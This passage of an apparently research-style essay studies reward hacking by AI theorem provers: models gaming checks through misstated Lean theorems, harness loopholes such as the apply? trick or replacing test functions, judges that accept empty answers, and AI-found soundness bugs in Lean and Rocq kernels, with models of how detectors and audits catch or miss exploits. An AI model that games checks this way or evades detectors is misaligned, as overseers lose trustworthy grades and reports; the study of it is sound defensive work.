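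This variation makes the search more likely to find a checker flaw first. In the 98% of cases without a shortcut, only a harness flaw could be found before it, and the checker's overall chance of coming first rises from 1 in 10 million to about 1 in 100,000. Harnesses also vary. Suppose one target in 1,000 has a correct statement, a flawless harness and no honest proof within reach. If the checker has a bug that the search can hit, a long enough search of that target will hit the bug first. The overall chance is then at least 1 in 1,000, even if $q$ for the checker is one in a trillion.

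Attempts can also depend on each other because of how the search works. Each round of AlphaProof Nexus starts from the previous round's unfinished proof, including notes on what went wrong. A thousand rounds that follow the same mistaken plan explore much less than a thousand attempts started from scratch.

$q$ also differs between models, as DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and Kimina-Prover show on `mathd_algebra_275`. It isn't clear whether $q$ rises or falls as models get stronger. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, tested models on short programming tasks and found that weaker models more often wrote programs that passed the standard tests but failed more thorough ones. But *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) reports that stronger models produce wrong outputs that pass fixed checks more often.

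Both could be right if they measure different things. Suppose a weak model gets 20 answers in 100 right and 4 of its 80 wrong answers pass, while a strong model gets 90 right and 2 of its 10 wrong answers pass. The strong model's wrong answers are more likely to pass (20% against 5%), but a smaller share of its passes are wrong (2% against 17%). Either way, a $q$ measured on one model is a poor guide to the next model.

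### Known bugs in the training data

A soundness bug is hard to hit by chance because an exploit needs all of its steps at once. But once someone publishes an exploit, a model can learn all the steps as one piece of text. The *critical-bugs* entry for the 2006 bug names a file in Rocq's test suite that contains the exploit. For a model that has memorized such a file, $q$ is roughly the chance that it reproduces the exploit while working on an unrelated theorem, multiplied by the chance that the checker still has the bug.

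If publication raised the checker's $q$ from $10^{-9}$ to $10^{-5}$ (another invented value), about 1 search in 1,000 would reach a checker flaw first. If there were no specification flaws, 1 in 11 would. Publication also raises $q$ for the other layers, but $q$ for specification flaws has less room to rise because a single tactic is already enough to exploit many of them. In the discussion that Rute started, Mert Ünsal of the Kimina team raised this concern when someone posted a proof of a miniF2F problem, warning that a large enough model could remember it.

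Developers usually fix a soundness bug around the time they publish it, which brings $q$ for that bug back to zero in new versions. Benchmarks, however, often stay on old versions. DeepSeek used Lean 4.9.0 for its 2025 prover, although version 4.18.0 was already out when it released the proofs. *Formal Conjectures* keeps frozen snapshots, including one for Lean 4.27.0, so that results stay comparable. Anyone who checks proofs with that version also keeps its soundness bugs, including any that are now public. No exploit recorded in solution search so far has involved a remembered soundness bug, but one would be most likely when a newly trained model is used with an old checker.

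### True goals that are very hard to prove

When the statement is correct and provable, the specification has no flaw to exploit, and the search normally ends with an honest proof before it finds a flaw in the harness or the checker. If each attempt has a 10% chance of finding an honest proof, and the other invented values stay the same, a harness exploit comes first in about one in 1,000 searches and a checker exploit in about one in 100 million.

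On a very hard problem, an honest proof may also be very unlikely, say one in a trillion per attempt. If an ordinary harness can be exploited with probability $10^{-4}$ per attempt, almost every search that gets a proof accepted will do so through a harness exploit. If a strict tool such as Comparator lowers that probability to one in a trillion too, the search will find a flaw in the checker first 99.8% of the time. The ordering then reverses, but the search would need about a billion attempts, and most searches would stop long before that.

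There is some evidence that undeserved passes become more common as honest solutions get harder to find. Stroebl and colleagues found that the share of false passes rose with the number of attempts, even though each attempt was independent. Models solved the easy tasks within a few attempts, so later attempts were on hard tasks, where wrong programs were more likely to pass. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) similarly found that false positives were more common on harder mathematics benchmarks. Both studies used checks much weaker than a proof kernel, so they support the general mechanism but don't provide an estimate of $q$ for a soundness bug.

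For open problems in Lean, search still seems to find flaws in the specification first. *Formal Conjectures* reports that its team regularly runs provers on the problems and that inspecting the resulting proofs and disproofs "primarily reveals misformalizations". Contributors have fixed 291 of them. The paper mentions bugs in Lean's proof kernel only as a theoretical weakness.

It can be hard to tell which kind of pass has occurred. Aristotle, a prover from the company Harmonic, proved a Lean version of Erdős problem 124. Ammanamanchi and colleagues say that Aristotle exploited a weaker formulation than Erdős had intended. According to *Formal Conjectures*, the statement contained an unintended extra hypothesis, but the proof did not use it. The two accounts may concern different faults, one in the wording of the problem and the other in its translation into Lean.

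AlphaProof Nexus provides a rough upper limit on $q$ for the harness and checker together. Tsoukalas and colleagues gave it up to 3,000 rounds on each of 353 Erdős problems, and it failed on 344. If every failed search ran to the limit, those searches took about 1.03 million rounds without producing an accepted proof, and so without finding any exploit. If the rounds were independent, zero successes in $n$ rounds would put $q$ below about $3/n$ with 95% confidence, or about 3 in a million per round here. They were not independent, so the true limit is looser. A search of this size would probably have missed a soundness bug with a $q$ of $10^{-7}$, and would have had only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding one with a $q$ of $10^{-9}$.

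## How does reward steer a learning system toward one kind of flaw?

The calculations so far treat $q$, the chance that one attempt exploits a given flaw, as constant, but reinforcement learning changes it. An exploit that earns reward becomes slightly more likely, so it earns reward more often and becomes more likely again. Whether this cycle starts depends on reward density, the share of a system's likely outputs that earn reward. A flaw that the system never triggers cannot affect training, however large the reward for exploiting it.

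### Learning from a group of attempts

DeepSeek-Prover-V2 learned partly through group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common method for tasks with a pass-or-fail check. The model makes a group of $G$ attempts at one problem, and attempt $i$ earns a reward $r_i$ of 1 or 0. The training procedure then computes each attempt's "advantage",

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma},$$

where $\bar r$ is the group's average reward and $\sigma$ its standard deviation. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and attempts with a negative one less likely.

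If $k$ of the $G$ attempts in a group pass, each passing attempt has an advantage of $\sqrt{(G-k)/k}$. In a group of 32, that is about 5.6 for a single pass, 1 for each of 16 passes and 0.18 for each of 31. If all 32 attempts pass or all fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

The table applies the invented values of $q$ from the previous section to rounds like those of Ren and colleagues, with 256 groups of 32, as if each exploit were available on every problem:

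| Layer | $q$ | Groups with at least one exploit | Exploits per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | $10^{-2}$ | 27.5% | 82 |
| Harness | $10^{-4}$ | 0.32% | 0.8 |
| Checker | $10^{-9}$ | 0.0000032% | 1 in 122,000 rounds |

At a $q$ of $10^{-9}$, a million groups (nearly 4,000 rounds) would have only about a 3% chance of producing a single exploit, so training would almost certainly never begin to reinforce it. Larger groups help only with exploits that are already fairly common. *Explorer-Zero* (2026), which proposes a training method for long tasks, calculates that at a success rate of 1%, about 85% of groups of 16 and 53% of groups of 64 carry no signal. For half of all groups to contain an exploit with a $q$ of $10^{-9}$, each group would need about 693 million attempts.

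### How many rewards does an exploit need?

In the discussion that Jiang started, Zhu remarked that a model only has to write `apply?` once to find the cheat. But finding it once may not be enough for it to spread. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) trained a small Qwen model with GRPO on mathematics problems, using another language model as the judge. Such judges sometimes accept empty answers, like a single opening brace or the words "Thought process:". The researchers planted 14 of these patterns in the model's earlier training data at different frequencies. They then multiplied how often the model produced each pattern by how often the judge accepted it to get the expected number of rewarded answers per training step, which they call exposure. Exposure is close to a direct measure of one exploit's reward density.

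An exploit spread in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, the first pattern to spread was the one with the highest exposure, but in only 6 was it also the one the judge accepted most readily. Six further runs had just two planted patterns, one that the model produced more often and one that the judge accepted more often. The pattern with the higher exposure won in all six.

In the main runs, no pattern took hold if it started with fewer than about 1.9 rewarded answers per step of 256. The patterns that took hold earned between 234 and 804 rewards before doing so. At a constant starting rate $q$, and with rounds the size of DeepSeek's, earning 234 rewards would take about 3 rounds for a $q$ of $10^{-2}$, 290 rounds for $10^{-4}$ and 29 million rounds for $10^{-9}$.

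These thresholds do not carry over to every training set-up. *Steering RL Training* gave Qwen3-4B programming problems and a harness that let a submission replace the function that tests it. Before training, the model did or attempted this in 0.09% of its answers, or about one answer every four or five steps. It still discovered the loophole in every run, after about 80 to 100 steps. At the starting rate, it would have made only about 20 attempts by then, far fewer than 234. By the end of training, it exploited the loophole 79% of the time. The two teams used very different training settings, which may account for much of the gap.

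In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) found similar variation in 325 training runs on programming problems. They recorded when at least half of a model's answers exploited a loophole. Models that exploited it more often at the start did not always reach that point sooner, but more attempts per problem and moving from easy problems to hard ones did bring it forward. Their simulator, fitted to a few small runs, predicted the typical time to reach that point with an error of 11.3%. The number of rewards an exploit needs may therefore vary by a factor of ten or more, but the hypothetical gap between harness and checker flaws is a factor of 100,000.

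### Why hard problems favour exploits

An exploit is reinforced most when it is the only attempt in its group to pass, so it should spread faster where honest solutions are rare. Lyu and colleagues tested this on hard problems, which the model had solved once or twice in eight tries, and easy ones, which it had solved five to seven times. Exploits took hold in 12 of the 21 runs with planted patterns on hard problems and in none of the 12 on easy ones. Some patterns failed to take hold on the easy set despite an exposure of up to 9.4. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) also reports fewer exploits on easier programming problems, and doubling the length of training made almost no difference.

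Exploits can also account for a growing share of a model's gains from training. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a stricter panel checked the criteria that a grader newly marked as met every 25 iterations. The share the panel rejected rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on scientific ones. The reward would not reveal this because it depends only on how many answers the check accepts, as *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) notes.

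### What each kind of flaw pays

How far an exploit spreads depends on how many problems it works on. Exploiting a misstated goal earns reward only on that problem and any others with the same mistake. It also has limited influence on training, because if one command proves the statement, all 32 attempts soon pass and the model learns nothing more from the group. The model may still learn a broader habit, such as looking for contradictory hypotheses, but that is also a legitimate way to prove correctly stated goals.

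A harness loophole can earn reward on every problem that the harness grades, often with the same few lines of code. Rewards from thousands of unrelated problems then reinforce one behaviour. In *Steering RL Training*, replacing the test function worked on every problem, whereas each kind of loophole in EleutherAI's coding problems worked on only about 29 problems on average. EleutherAI's Qwen 3 models were slow to learn these loopholes, and the measure of cheating rose about five times more slowly than the reward. This difference would be expected if models learn a loophole faster when it works on more problems. But it could also arise because some of EleutherAI's loopholes were harder to use, or because, as EleutherAI suspects, these models don't carry a tendency to cheat from one problem to the next.

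A proof of `False` would earn reward on every problem, in any harness that relies on the same checker, because the model could paste the same text into each proof and derive whatever the problem asked for. Given how common each kind of flaw is and how much reward it earns, we should expect search to exploit specification flaws first, harness loopholes to spread fastest, and a soundness bug to come last but then displace the other exploits completely.

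Within one training run, however, every problem may go through the same harness, so a harness loophole can earn reward on just as many problems as a proof of `False`. If every attempt already passes by using the loophole, every advantage is zero, and training would not favor exploiting a soundness bug. That exploit could become dominant only if many attempts were still failing, for instance after someone repaired the harness.

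The experiments with judges support this reasoning. In three of four runs, a second planted pattern began with lower exposure than the early winner but replaced it before training ended, because the judge accepted it more often. A pattern keeps growing only while its acceptance rate is above the group's average. A proof of `False` would be accepted 100% of the time, so it would displace an exploit that works 60% of the time but not one that never fails. No reported training run has tested this with a real soundness bug.

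### Why did DeepSeek's model use `apply?` so rarely?

Only 1 of the 439 released miniF2F proofs contained the `apply?` trick, though it should have appeared in most of them if harness loopholes spread so well. In the discussion that Jiang started, Rute was surprised that the model had not used the trick more, since the trick seemed able to solve everything.

Part of the answer is that `apply?` worked only together with an undeclared universe level. Suppose 1 in 20 proofs containing `apply?` also had one, so that proofs with `apply?` passed 5% of the time, while the model's other attempts at the same problem passed 30% of the time. GRPO would then make `apply?` less common. The model had to produce both together often enough for training to reinforce the pair.

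Leni Aniva proposed that DeepSeek had not trained the model long enough for its outputs to collapse onto one trick. Poiroux suggested that the model used `apply?` when it had no other way to get unstuck. Ren and colleagues' choice of training problems fits Poiroux's explanation, because they kept only problems the model could already solve before GRPO began. On those problems, honest proofs usually earned reward too, so an exploit earned a smaller advantage.

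The miniF2F proof offers a further clue. It uses `apply?` on an intermediate step, a version of the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means:

$$\frac{x_0 + \dots + x_{m-1}}{m} \ge (x_0 \cdots x_{m-1})^{1/m}.$$

In *A more robust RL pipeline?*, which GasStationManager (2025) started, Zhu noticed that the exponent $1/m$ uses natural-number division, which makes the step false as written. If $m$ is 2 and both numbers are 0, the left side is 0, but the exponent rounds down to 0 and Lean defines $0^0$ as 1. The model had written a step that has no valid proof and used `apply?` in place of one.

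The small model's scores are consistent with this. Reasoning in words before writing a proof, rather than writing it directly, raised its miniF2F score from 75.0% to 82.0%. On the much harder PutnamBench, however, it solved 11 problems with reasoning and 23 without when given 1,024 attempts per problem. At 32 attempts, the gap was only two problems. The Putnam passes that relied on the bug probably explain at least part of this reversal.

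GRPO may not have taught the model the trick. Kelly Davis read the paper as applying GRPO only to proofs with reasoning. If so, direct proofs came mainly from an earlier stage called expert iteration, in which the model attempts problems it has not yet solved and trains on every proof that passes. That stage would also favour exploits on hard problems, but it does not penalize failed uses of `apply?`. It also drops each problem once the model has "solved" it, which limits how many examples of an exploit can build up.

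The published proofs can't settle the question, because DeepSeek released one proof per solved problem and not the millions of attempts behind them. Its training records could distinguish the explanations:

| Explanation | What the records would show |
|---|---|
| Too little training | The full trick was still becoming more common when training stopped |
| Two ingredients needed | `apply?` without an undeclared universe level became rarer, even as the full trick spread |
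| Used only when stuck | The trick appeared mostly on problems with few or no honest passes |
| Hidden by the choice of proofs | The trick was more common among all passing attempts than among released proofs |

Researchers could also train a prover on Lean 4.9.0 after planting the full trick at several frequencies, as Lyu and colleagues did with their patterns. If the trick came to dominate at the higher frequencies, reward density would mostly explain why it was originally rare. On present evidence, the need for two ingredients and the supply of genuine proofs explain the puzzle best, though longer training might still have let the trick spread.

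### Partial credit

Most attempts at hard problems receive no reward, so developers often add partial credit. *Explorer-Zero* rewards completed subtasks so that failed attempts no longer all score the same. In code optimization, the speed-up provides partial credit because a small improvement earns a slightly higher score.

Partial credit can make a complicated exploit far easier to reach. The four-step exploit in the previous section, with a 1 in 200 chance at each step, takes 1.6 billion attempts on average if the score rises only after the last step. If the score rises after every step and the search builds on the best result so far, each step takes about 200 attempts, or 800 in total. A search could improve a GPU routine's score this way by moving one operation at a time onto a hidden stream, since each move would lower the measured time. An evolutionary system that keeps varying its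 fastest routines, as the AI CUDA Engineer did, would preserve every move.

Soundness bugs rarely offer such a path. A search for the 2026 bug in nested types, for example, would score zero until the last step. A score that rewarded crashes in the proof kernel, or disagreements between two checkers, could lead a search toward soundness bugs, but a team that only wants proofs has no reason to use one.

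Partial credit also adds new parts to the harness, and models exploit them. *ScalePRM* (2025) describes models that earned credit for the share of their reasoning steps that were correct. Some split simple operations into many steps to raise that share. Under a different formula, models put the whole solution into one step and scored 1 out of 1. Others appended a problem they had already solved, and the grader gave full marks for that problem. Their accuracy on tests fell to nearly zero while their training reward reached its maximum.

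Early in GRPO training, DeepSeek used a kind of partial credit, penalizing proofs that left out lemmas from the model's own plan. This discourages the model from dropping a step it cannot prove, so it might push the model toward an exploit that covers the step, though nobody has tested that.

### Changing what earns reward

Developers can make exploits less common by removing the problems that favour them. One method is negation filtering, in which a prover tries to prove the negation of each statement. If it succeeds, the statement is false and developers drop it. *FormalMATH* (Yu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) used DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 to filter machine-translated problems this way, which removed 1.6% of the statements. One removed statement gave a supposedly complete list of the numbers with a certain property, and the prover refuted it by checking the number 7.

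That is a small part of the clean-up. Before that step, several language models had compared the statements with the original problems, which cut the surviving share from 92.4% to 32.7%. Human experts then rejected more than a quarter of the statements that had passed every automatic check.

Negation filtering mainly protects the harness and the checker. An attempt to prove a false statement can pass only by exploiting one of those two layers, and if only one attempt succeeds, it receives the largest possible advantage. Filtering does not remove statements that are too easy. The miniF2F problem with the fourth root that rounds to 1 has a contradictory hypothesis, which makes the theorem true, so no prover can prove its negation and the filter keeps it. One can catch this flaw by replacing the conclusion with `False` and checking whether the prover still succeeds.

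GasStationManager proposes keeping some false statements as "canaries". If a proof of one passes, something in the harness or the checker is broken. A statement paired with its negation works similarly, because the two should never both pass. GasStationManager worries that developers who discard every model a canary catches may select models that avoid canaries but still cheat elsewhere. Rute adds that a language model may not try to prove something blatantly false, so canaries would have to look plausible. If canaries never earn a reward or a penalty, every attempt at one scores 0 and GRPO makes no update from those attempts. Canaries would then reveal flaws without training the model to avoid them.

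Another approach is to penalize exploits directly. In *Steering RL Training*, a perfect detector with a penalty equal to the reward for a correct answer kept exploitation at about 0%. Discarding the detected answers instead of penalizing them let exploitation rise to 0.9%, because the model kept trying to replace the test function even in correct solutions.

Imperfect detectors are less reliable, especially on hard problems. Suppose a detector catches a share $d$ of exploits and the penalty cancels their reward. Exploits then earn $1-d$ on average. If the model's other attempts earn $h$ on average, training still reinforces the exploit whenever

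$$1-d > h.$$

If a detector catches 90% of exploits, their average reward is 0.1. That is enough for exploits to spread on a problem where other attempts pass 5% of the time, but not on one where other attempts pass 20% of the time. In one run with a simulated detector of 90% accuracy, exploits spread despite the penalty.

If a strict check is too slow to run on every proof, developers can use it where catching an exploit would affect training most. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (2026) derives how much each correction reduces the reinforcement of exploits in a simplified GRPO that subtracts the group's average but doesn't divide by $\sigma$. In a group of 32, catching a lone exploit reduces that reinforcement 31 times as much as catching any one of 31 exploits. For Lean, this suggests running Comparator first on problems where only one or two attempts passed. Even then, a proof could still earn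 full reward by exploiting a soundness bug that survives export.

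## Which checker bugs has AI found, and do they refute the ordering?

Between March and September 2026, people working with language models found about fifteen ways to prove `False` in Rocq, in Lean's proof kernel and in Lean's independent checkers. These soundness bugs are weak evidence against the claim that search finds such bugs last, because most of the people who found them had told the model to look for errors in a checker, and a search like that can hardly find anything else.

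### Ten proofs of `False` in three days

In March 2026, Stérin set Claude Opus 4.6, a language model from Anthropic, to look for soundness bugs in proof checkers. The model started from expert tips and a list of past bugs. In about 72 hours, it produced seven proofs of `False` in Rocq, two in nanoda and one in lean4lean, but none in Lean's official proof kernel.

That is about one proof of `False` every seven hours. The Rocq developers' list of bugs has grown by seven every two to three years, on average. The result also shows a limit of the earlier calculation, which assumed that a prover had to hit each step by luck and so needed a billion attempts to produce a soundness exploit. A model that reads the checker's code can find a missing check, work out what it lets through and build the rest of the exploit on purpose, testing each piece as it goes.

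The list of past bugs probably helped a great deal, because Rocq's soundness bugs cluster in a few places and the old ones show where to look for new ones. We don't know how the model would have done without the list and the tips. A prover in training would get neither in its instructions, although it may well remember parts of the Rocq list, which is public.

The model found nothing in Lean's official proof kernel in March, but it may have missed a bug. VulnCheck's *Lean 4 Kernel Type Checking Bypass via Mismatched Structure Projections*, a security advisory from August 2026, lists every version of Lean 4 before 4.32.2 as vulnerable to a bug that became known in July. If that range is right, the kernel already had the bug when the model searched it.

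### A verified program and its surroundings

In April, Kiran Gopinathan tested lean-zip, a compression library that AI agents had written in Lean and proved correct. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* explains that Gopinathan first removed the theorems, the documentation and an optional link to the standard C library. A Claude agent then worked on the code over a weekend with a fuzzer and several tools for detecting memory errors.

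The agent started 16 fuzzers against six parts of the library and wrote 48 test files modelled on known vulnerabilities in zlib, the standard compression library. The fuzzers ran for about 19 hours and produced four inputs that crashed the program. The investigation revealed the two flaws described earlier: a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime and a crash in the unverified code that reads archive headers. A 156-byte archive whose header specifies an enormous file size can trigger either one. The overflow affected every version of Lean 4 up to that date.

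Gopinathan hid the theorems because an agent with evidence that the code was verified might have given up early. If that worry is justified, the information a model has about which code is reliable affects which layer it searches. Most writing about Lean describes the proof kernel as the trustworthy part, so a model trained on it may look for flaws elsewhere first. Nobody seems to have tested that.

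### Two bugs in Lean's proof kernel within a week

On 22 July, Lean's developers released version 4.32.1 to fix a soundness bug (issue 14484) that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model. The bug concerned free variables, placeholders that nothing in the surrounding expression defines. The proof kernel rejected them in definitions and theorems but allowed them in "opaque" declarations, whose values the rest of Lean cannot access.

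According to Lean's release note, a malicious metaprogram could use this gap to prove `False` if it ran in the same process as the proof kernel. People who checked proofs with Comparator were safe. The note credits Hulin and the model but doesn't describe the search. An ordinary proof has no use for a free variable in an opaque declaration, so Hulin was probably looking for a bug.

Three days later, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture states that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you will always reach 1. Kumar's Lean file contained no `sorry`, and it passed both Lean's proof kernel and a copy of nanoda that was about a week out of date. Machine Logic jokingly announced it as "sensational news".

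On 28 July, Gopinathan reduced the file to a short proof of `False` and reported it as issue 14576. Lean's developers pushed a fix within an hour of the report, and new releases followed. Leonardo de Moura, Lean's chief architect, gives this sequence of events in a postmortem that skybrian quotes.

Lean's proof kernel did not check the parameter of a nested type, the earlier example of a bug that ordinary proofs cannot reach. nanoda did check that parameter, but old versions had an unrelated bug that let them accept the malformed term in Kumar's file. Jeremy Chen had independently reported the nanoda bug, and a fix was available a week before Gopinathan's report.

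The Lean Kernel Arena now includes the bad proof among its tests. Lean's *Test "nested-unused-param"* gives results for 19 programs. Fifteen reject the proof, including the current versions of Lean, nanoda and lean4lean. Lean 4.28.0 still accepts it, which should concern anyone who keeps an old version to keep benchmark scores comparable. Of the other three programs, one only parses its input and two are checkers that reach no verdict.

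VulnCheck rates the bug as medium severity, at 6.8 out of 10. To exploit it, an attacker has to get somebody to run a metaprogram, for example by building a malicious project. This is hard when the target is a careful mathematician, but a training harness that allows metaprograms runs the submitter's code by design.

### What was Kumar's model trying to do?

The importance of the Collatz case depends on what Kumar asked the model to do. If the task was to settle the conjecture and the model used a soundness bug to do it, this was solution search. It would then be the first known case of a prover getting a false statement past a proof kernel without being told to look for flaws. (Nobody knows whether the Collatz conjecture is true, but Kumar's argument would have proved any statement.) If Kumar asked for a bug, or already had one and wanted a striking use for it, this was flaw search.

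De Moura's postmortem describes the file as made "with AI assistance", which is consistent with either possibility. The model seems to have done a good part of the construction. Kumar told Lean's developers that the overlap with the nanoda bug was probably a coincidence, but could not rule out that the model had seen the public report of that bug.

*Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* describes a bet between two formal-methods specialists, Max and Thomas, on whether a flawed AI proof will fool Lean experts. It treats the disproof as a stunt, and reports that Kumar found the bug and used it "cheekily" in the launch of a company. The company uses Candle, a formally verified proof checker that Kumar helped to write, so it stood to gain from a public failure of Lean. The essay adds that both Claude and anyone who reviewed the disproof could tell it was cheating.

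Both accounts could be true, because finding a bug and publishing a false disproof are separate events. Kumar could have come across the bug while a model was working on the Collatz conjecture, then decided the result would make a good demonstration. The company launch explains why the disproof was published but is little evidence of how the bug was found.

The proof uses a metaprogram to bypass the elaborator, and an ordinary prover has little reason to write one. Its malformed term was also tailored to the old version of nanoda, which would have been unnecessary if Lean was the only checker. Either somebody wanted the proof to pass both checkers, or the model was working against a harness that ran both. On balance, this evidence favours a deliberate search for flaws, but it isn't conclusive, because an agent that had to satisfy both checkers and could not solve the problem honestly would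 have had the same reason to build such a term.

Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the fix for Lean, suggested another explanation for the timing: models strong enough to find the bug had only just become available. That would also explain why Hulin and Kumar found different bugs within days of each other, four months after Stérin's model had found none in the same program. His explanation fits either account of Kumar's aim. It is unclear what the model was told to do, how much Kumar steered it, and whether it had seen the nanoda report. The prompts and the model's working notes would probably show all three.

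### The August and September releases

Lean's release notes for version 4.33.0, from 10 August, list 12 changes to the proof kernel and its surroundings. Five of these fix soundness problems, including the two from July. One of the other three arose because the kernel failed to recognize some expressions that simplify to `Prop`, Lean's type of propositions, and it affected people who used Comparator without an independent checker. Another involved a clash between names that users choose and names the kernel generates for nested types, and it did not affect Comparator users. The notes don't mention AI for these two, so they are not among the fifteen.

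Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then used the company's internal models to find three more ways to prove `False`. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026), which accompanied the 14 September release, describes all three.

One bug involved how the proof kernel stored equalities. The kernel often has to check whether two expressions are equal by definition, and it grouped expressions it had found equal. If it had matched A with B and B with C, it also treated A and C as equal. But its test misses some true equalities, so a direct comparison of A and C might have failed. The result therefore depended on which comparisons had come earlier. A crafted input could exploit this to make the kernel build a faulty recursor, the rule it generates for induction over a type, which made `False` provable. An OpenAI agent later wrote two different exploits for this bug, and nanoda rejects both.

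Another bug involved Lean's rule that any two proofs of the same proposition count as equal. The rule is safe only if nobody can extract data from a proof, since otherwise two "equal" proofs could contain different numbers, which would then have to be equal too. Lean's kernel has a guard against this, but when it could not determine whether something was a proposition, it treated it as a non-proposition and skipped the guard. nanoda also accepted the resulting proof of `False`, but lean4lean probably does not have the bug.

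The remaining route went through Lean's runtime. For each object in memory, the runtime keeps a 32-bit count of how many places use it, and frees the object when the count falls to zero. If the count exceeds its maximum, it wraps around, and the runtime can free an object that the proof kernel is still using. On a machine with at least 18 GB of free memory, someone could use this to prove `False`. The faulty code is outside the kernel, but under the rule for borderline cases this counts as a soundness bug because it made the kernel accept a false proof. The overflow that Gopinathan's agent found in April was also in the runtime, but nobody showed that it could make the kernel accept anything false.

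According to the Lean Language Reference, all three routes need a deliberately constructed input, so they matter to people who check proofs from untrusted sources, not to people who compile only their own code. As a precaution, Lean's developers also made the proof kernel check the types of the recursors it generates and, by default, limited the whole numbers it computes to 128 MB each. They also stopped Lean from building with versions of GMP, its usual arithmetic library, older than 6.3.0, because bugs in those versions could make Lean unsound in rare cases.

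The string bug that Trail of Bits described in September came from a less targeted search. The firm was using GPT-5.6 to try out a new skill (a reusable set of instructions) for reviewing code. The bug is in compiled code, and it makes it possible to prove a false theorem only where a harness permits `native_decide`. The report covered two faults in the same function: a memory error, which Lean's developers fixed within about three hours, and a mismatch between the function's definition and its compiled version, which took five days.

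The cases compare as follows:

| Case | Aim of the search | Human help | Compute | Layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stérin, March | Flaws in checkers | Expert tips and a list of past bugs | About 72 hours | Checker (Rocq, nanoda, lean4lean) |
| lean-zip, April | Flaws in a running program | Gopinathan prepared the code and tools | 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours | Specification and harness |
| Issue 14484, July | Probably flaws in the proof kernel | Hulin worked with the model | Not reported | Checker, but Comparator users were safe |
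| Issue 14576, July | Disputed | Kumar's share is unclear | Not reported | Checker, including for Comparator users |
| Selsam, by September | Flaws in the proof kernel, according to Lean | Not reported | Not reported | Checker, once through the runtime |
| String bug, September | Flaws in code under review | Trail of Bits supplied the review skill | Not reported | Harness |

### Why these cases do not reverse the order

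These discoveries refute the stronger claim, sometimes made, that soundness bugs are practically out of reach. They don't refute the ordering, because hardly any of the searches were free to target other layers. Stérin's model was used to look for errors in checkers, so it would have reported soundness bugs even if misstated theorems were far more common. The Lean Language Reference attributes Selsam's findings to "AI adversarial testing", which also suggests a search aimed at the checker.

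A fair comparison would let the search find flaws in any layer. Researchers could give a model a set of formal problems, an ordinary grading script and the checker's source code, ask it to find any way to get an undeserved pass, and record which kind of flaw it exploits first. They could then repeat the experiment without mentioning flaws. None of the six searches in the table worked like this. The lean-zip test came closest, since its agent could have found errors in the verified code, the unverified code or the runtime, but its design excluded bugs in the proof kernel from the search.

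The July bug also provides some evidence for the ordering. If VulnCheck's range of versions is right, the bug was present throughout the period in which companies trained provers against Lean 4, including in version 4.9.0, which DeepSeek used for DeepSeek-Prover-V2. During its training, the model learned the `apply?` trick, and it passed several misstated problems. If it had also learned to prove `False`, it could have solved nearly every problem in PutnamBench, but its best version had only 47 valid solutions out of 657.

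This argument has limits. The model could have found a soundness exploit by chance once or twice without learning it, and nobody would have noticed. The bug also needs a metaprogram, and it is unknown how much freedom DeepSeek's script gave to metaprograms. Still, the prover could at least in theory have exploited all three kinds of flaw, and as far as anyone can tell, it exploited only misstatements and a harness loophole.

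The effort required also supports the ordering, at least for a single undeserved pass. Stérin's model needed about seven hours per proof of `False`, with expert help, while one familiar tactic is enough to exploit the miniF2F problem whose fourth root rounds to 1. But seven hours is a short time to spend on a proof of `False` for somebody who wants to pass a whole benchmark undeservedly.

### Where the ordering is exposed

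The defence so far depends on a clear line between solution search and flaw search, which capable agents may blur. An agent that cannot prove its theorem may start to read the code that judges it. Suppose it spends a share $s$ of its time looking for soundness bugs, and that finding one takes $h$ hours of such work on average. It will then find one after about

$$\frac{h}{s}$$

hours in total. With Stérin's average of 7.2 hours and an invented share of one in a thousand, that is 7,200 hours for one agent. A thousand agents working in parallel would need about seven hours.

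This estimate is generous to the agents because Stérin's model had help and the average includes Rocq, where it did best. The same search found nothing in Lean's official proof kernel. An agent that drifts away from its task could also inspect the grading script or look for a mistake in the statement. Both are much shorter than a proof kernel, so it would probably find flaws there first if there were any. But finding a soundness bug no longer takes an extremely long time, so the ordering now depends much more on easier flaws being available.

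In *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, Max writes that it is unclear whether OpenAI found all its soundness bugs deliberately or whether some turned up when models were cheating for reward. Lean's description of the work as adversarial testing counts against the second possibility, and Max offers no evidence for it beyond the general tendency of reinforcement learning to produce cheating. If OpenAI confirmed that a training run had produced one of the bugs, it would be the first known soundness bug to emerge from solution search. The run would still fit the predicted order if the model had exploited misstatements and loopholes in the script before it turned to the proof kernel.

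The Collatz disproof would also be less surprising than it seems, even if Kumar had asked only for a solution. The conjecture is short and hard to misstate, nobody has a genuine proof or disproof of it, and running two checkers blocks many easier tricks. In the earlier calculations, search reached a checker flaw first under these conditions, so the case would confirm the exception without overturning the general rule.

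Important problems increasingly meet the same conditions. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* describes a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic found with Claude and announced on 20 November 2026. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean. A day after the announcement, the Lean FRO said it had run the code through Lean's checker and had "full confidence" in the result.

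Experts can read the statement of such a theorem and the definitions behind it, but no human can read 17 million lines of proof. Most of the remaining doubt therefore falls on the checker and the software around it. Hindustan Times says that Lean's proof kernel exists in several programming languages and that a bug in one version is unlikely to occur in another. This is probably true of most bugs, but one bug that Selsam reported was in both Lean's kernel and nanoda.

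## Could the ordering be an artefact of what gets looked for and noticed?

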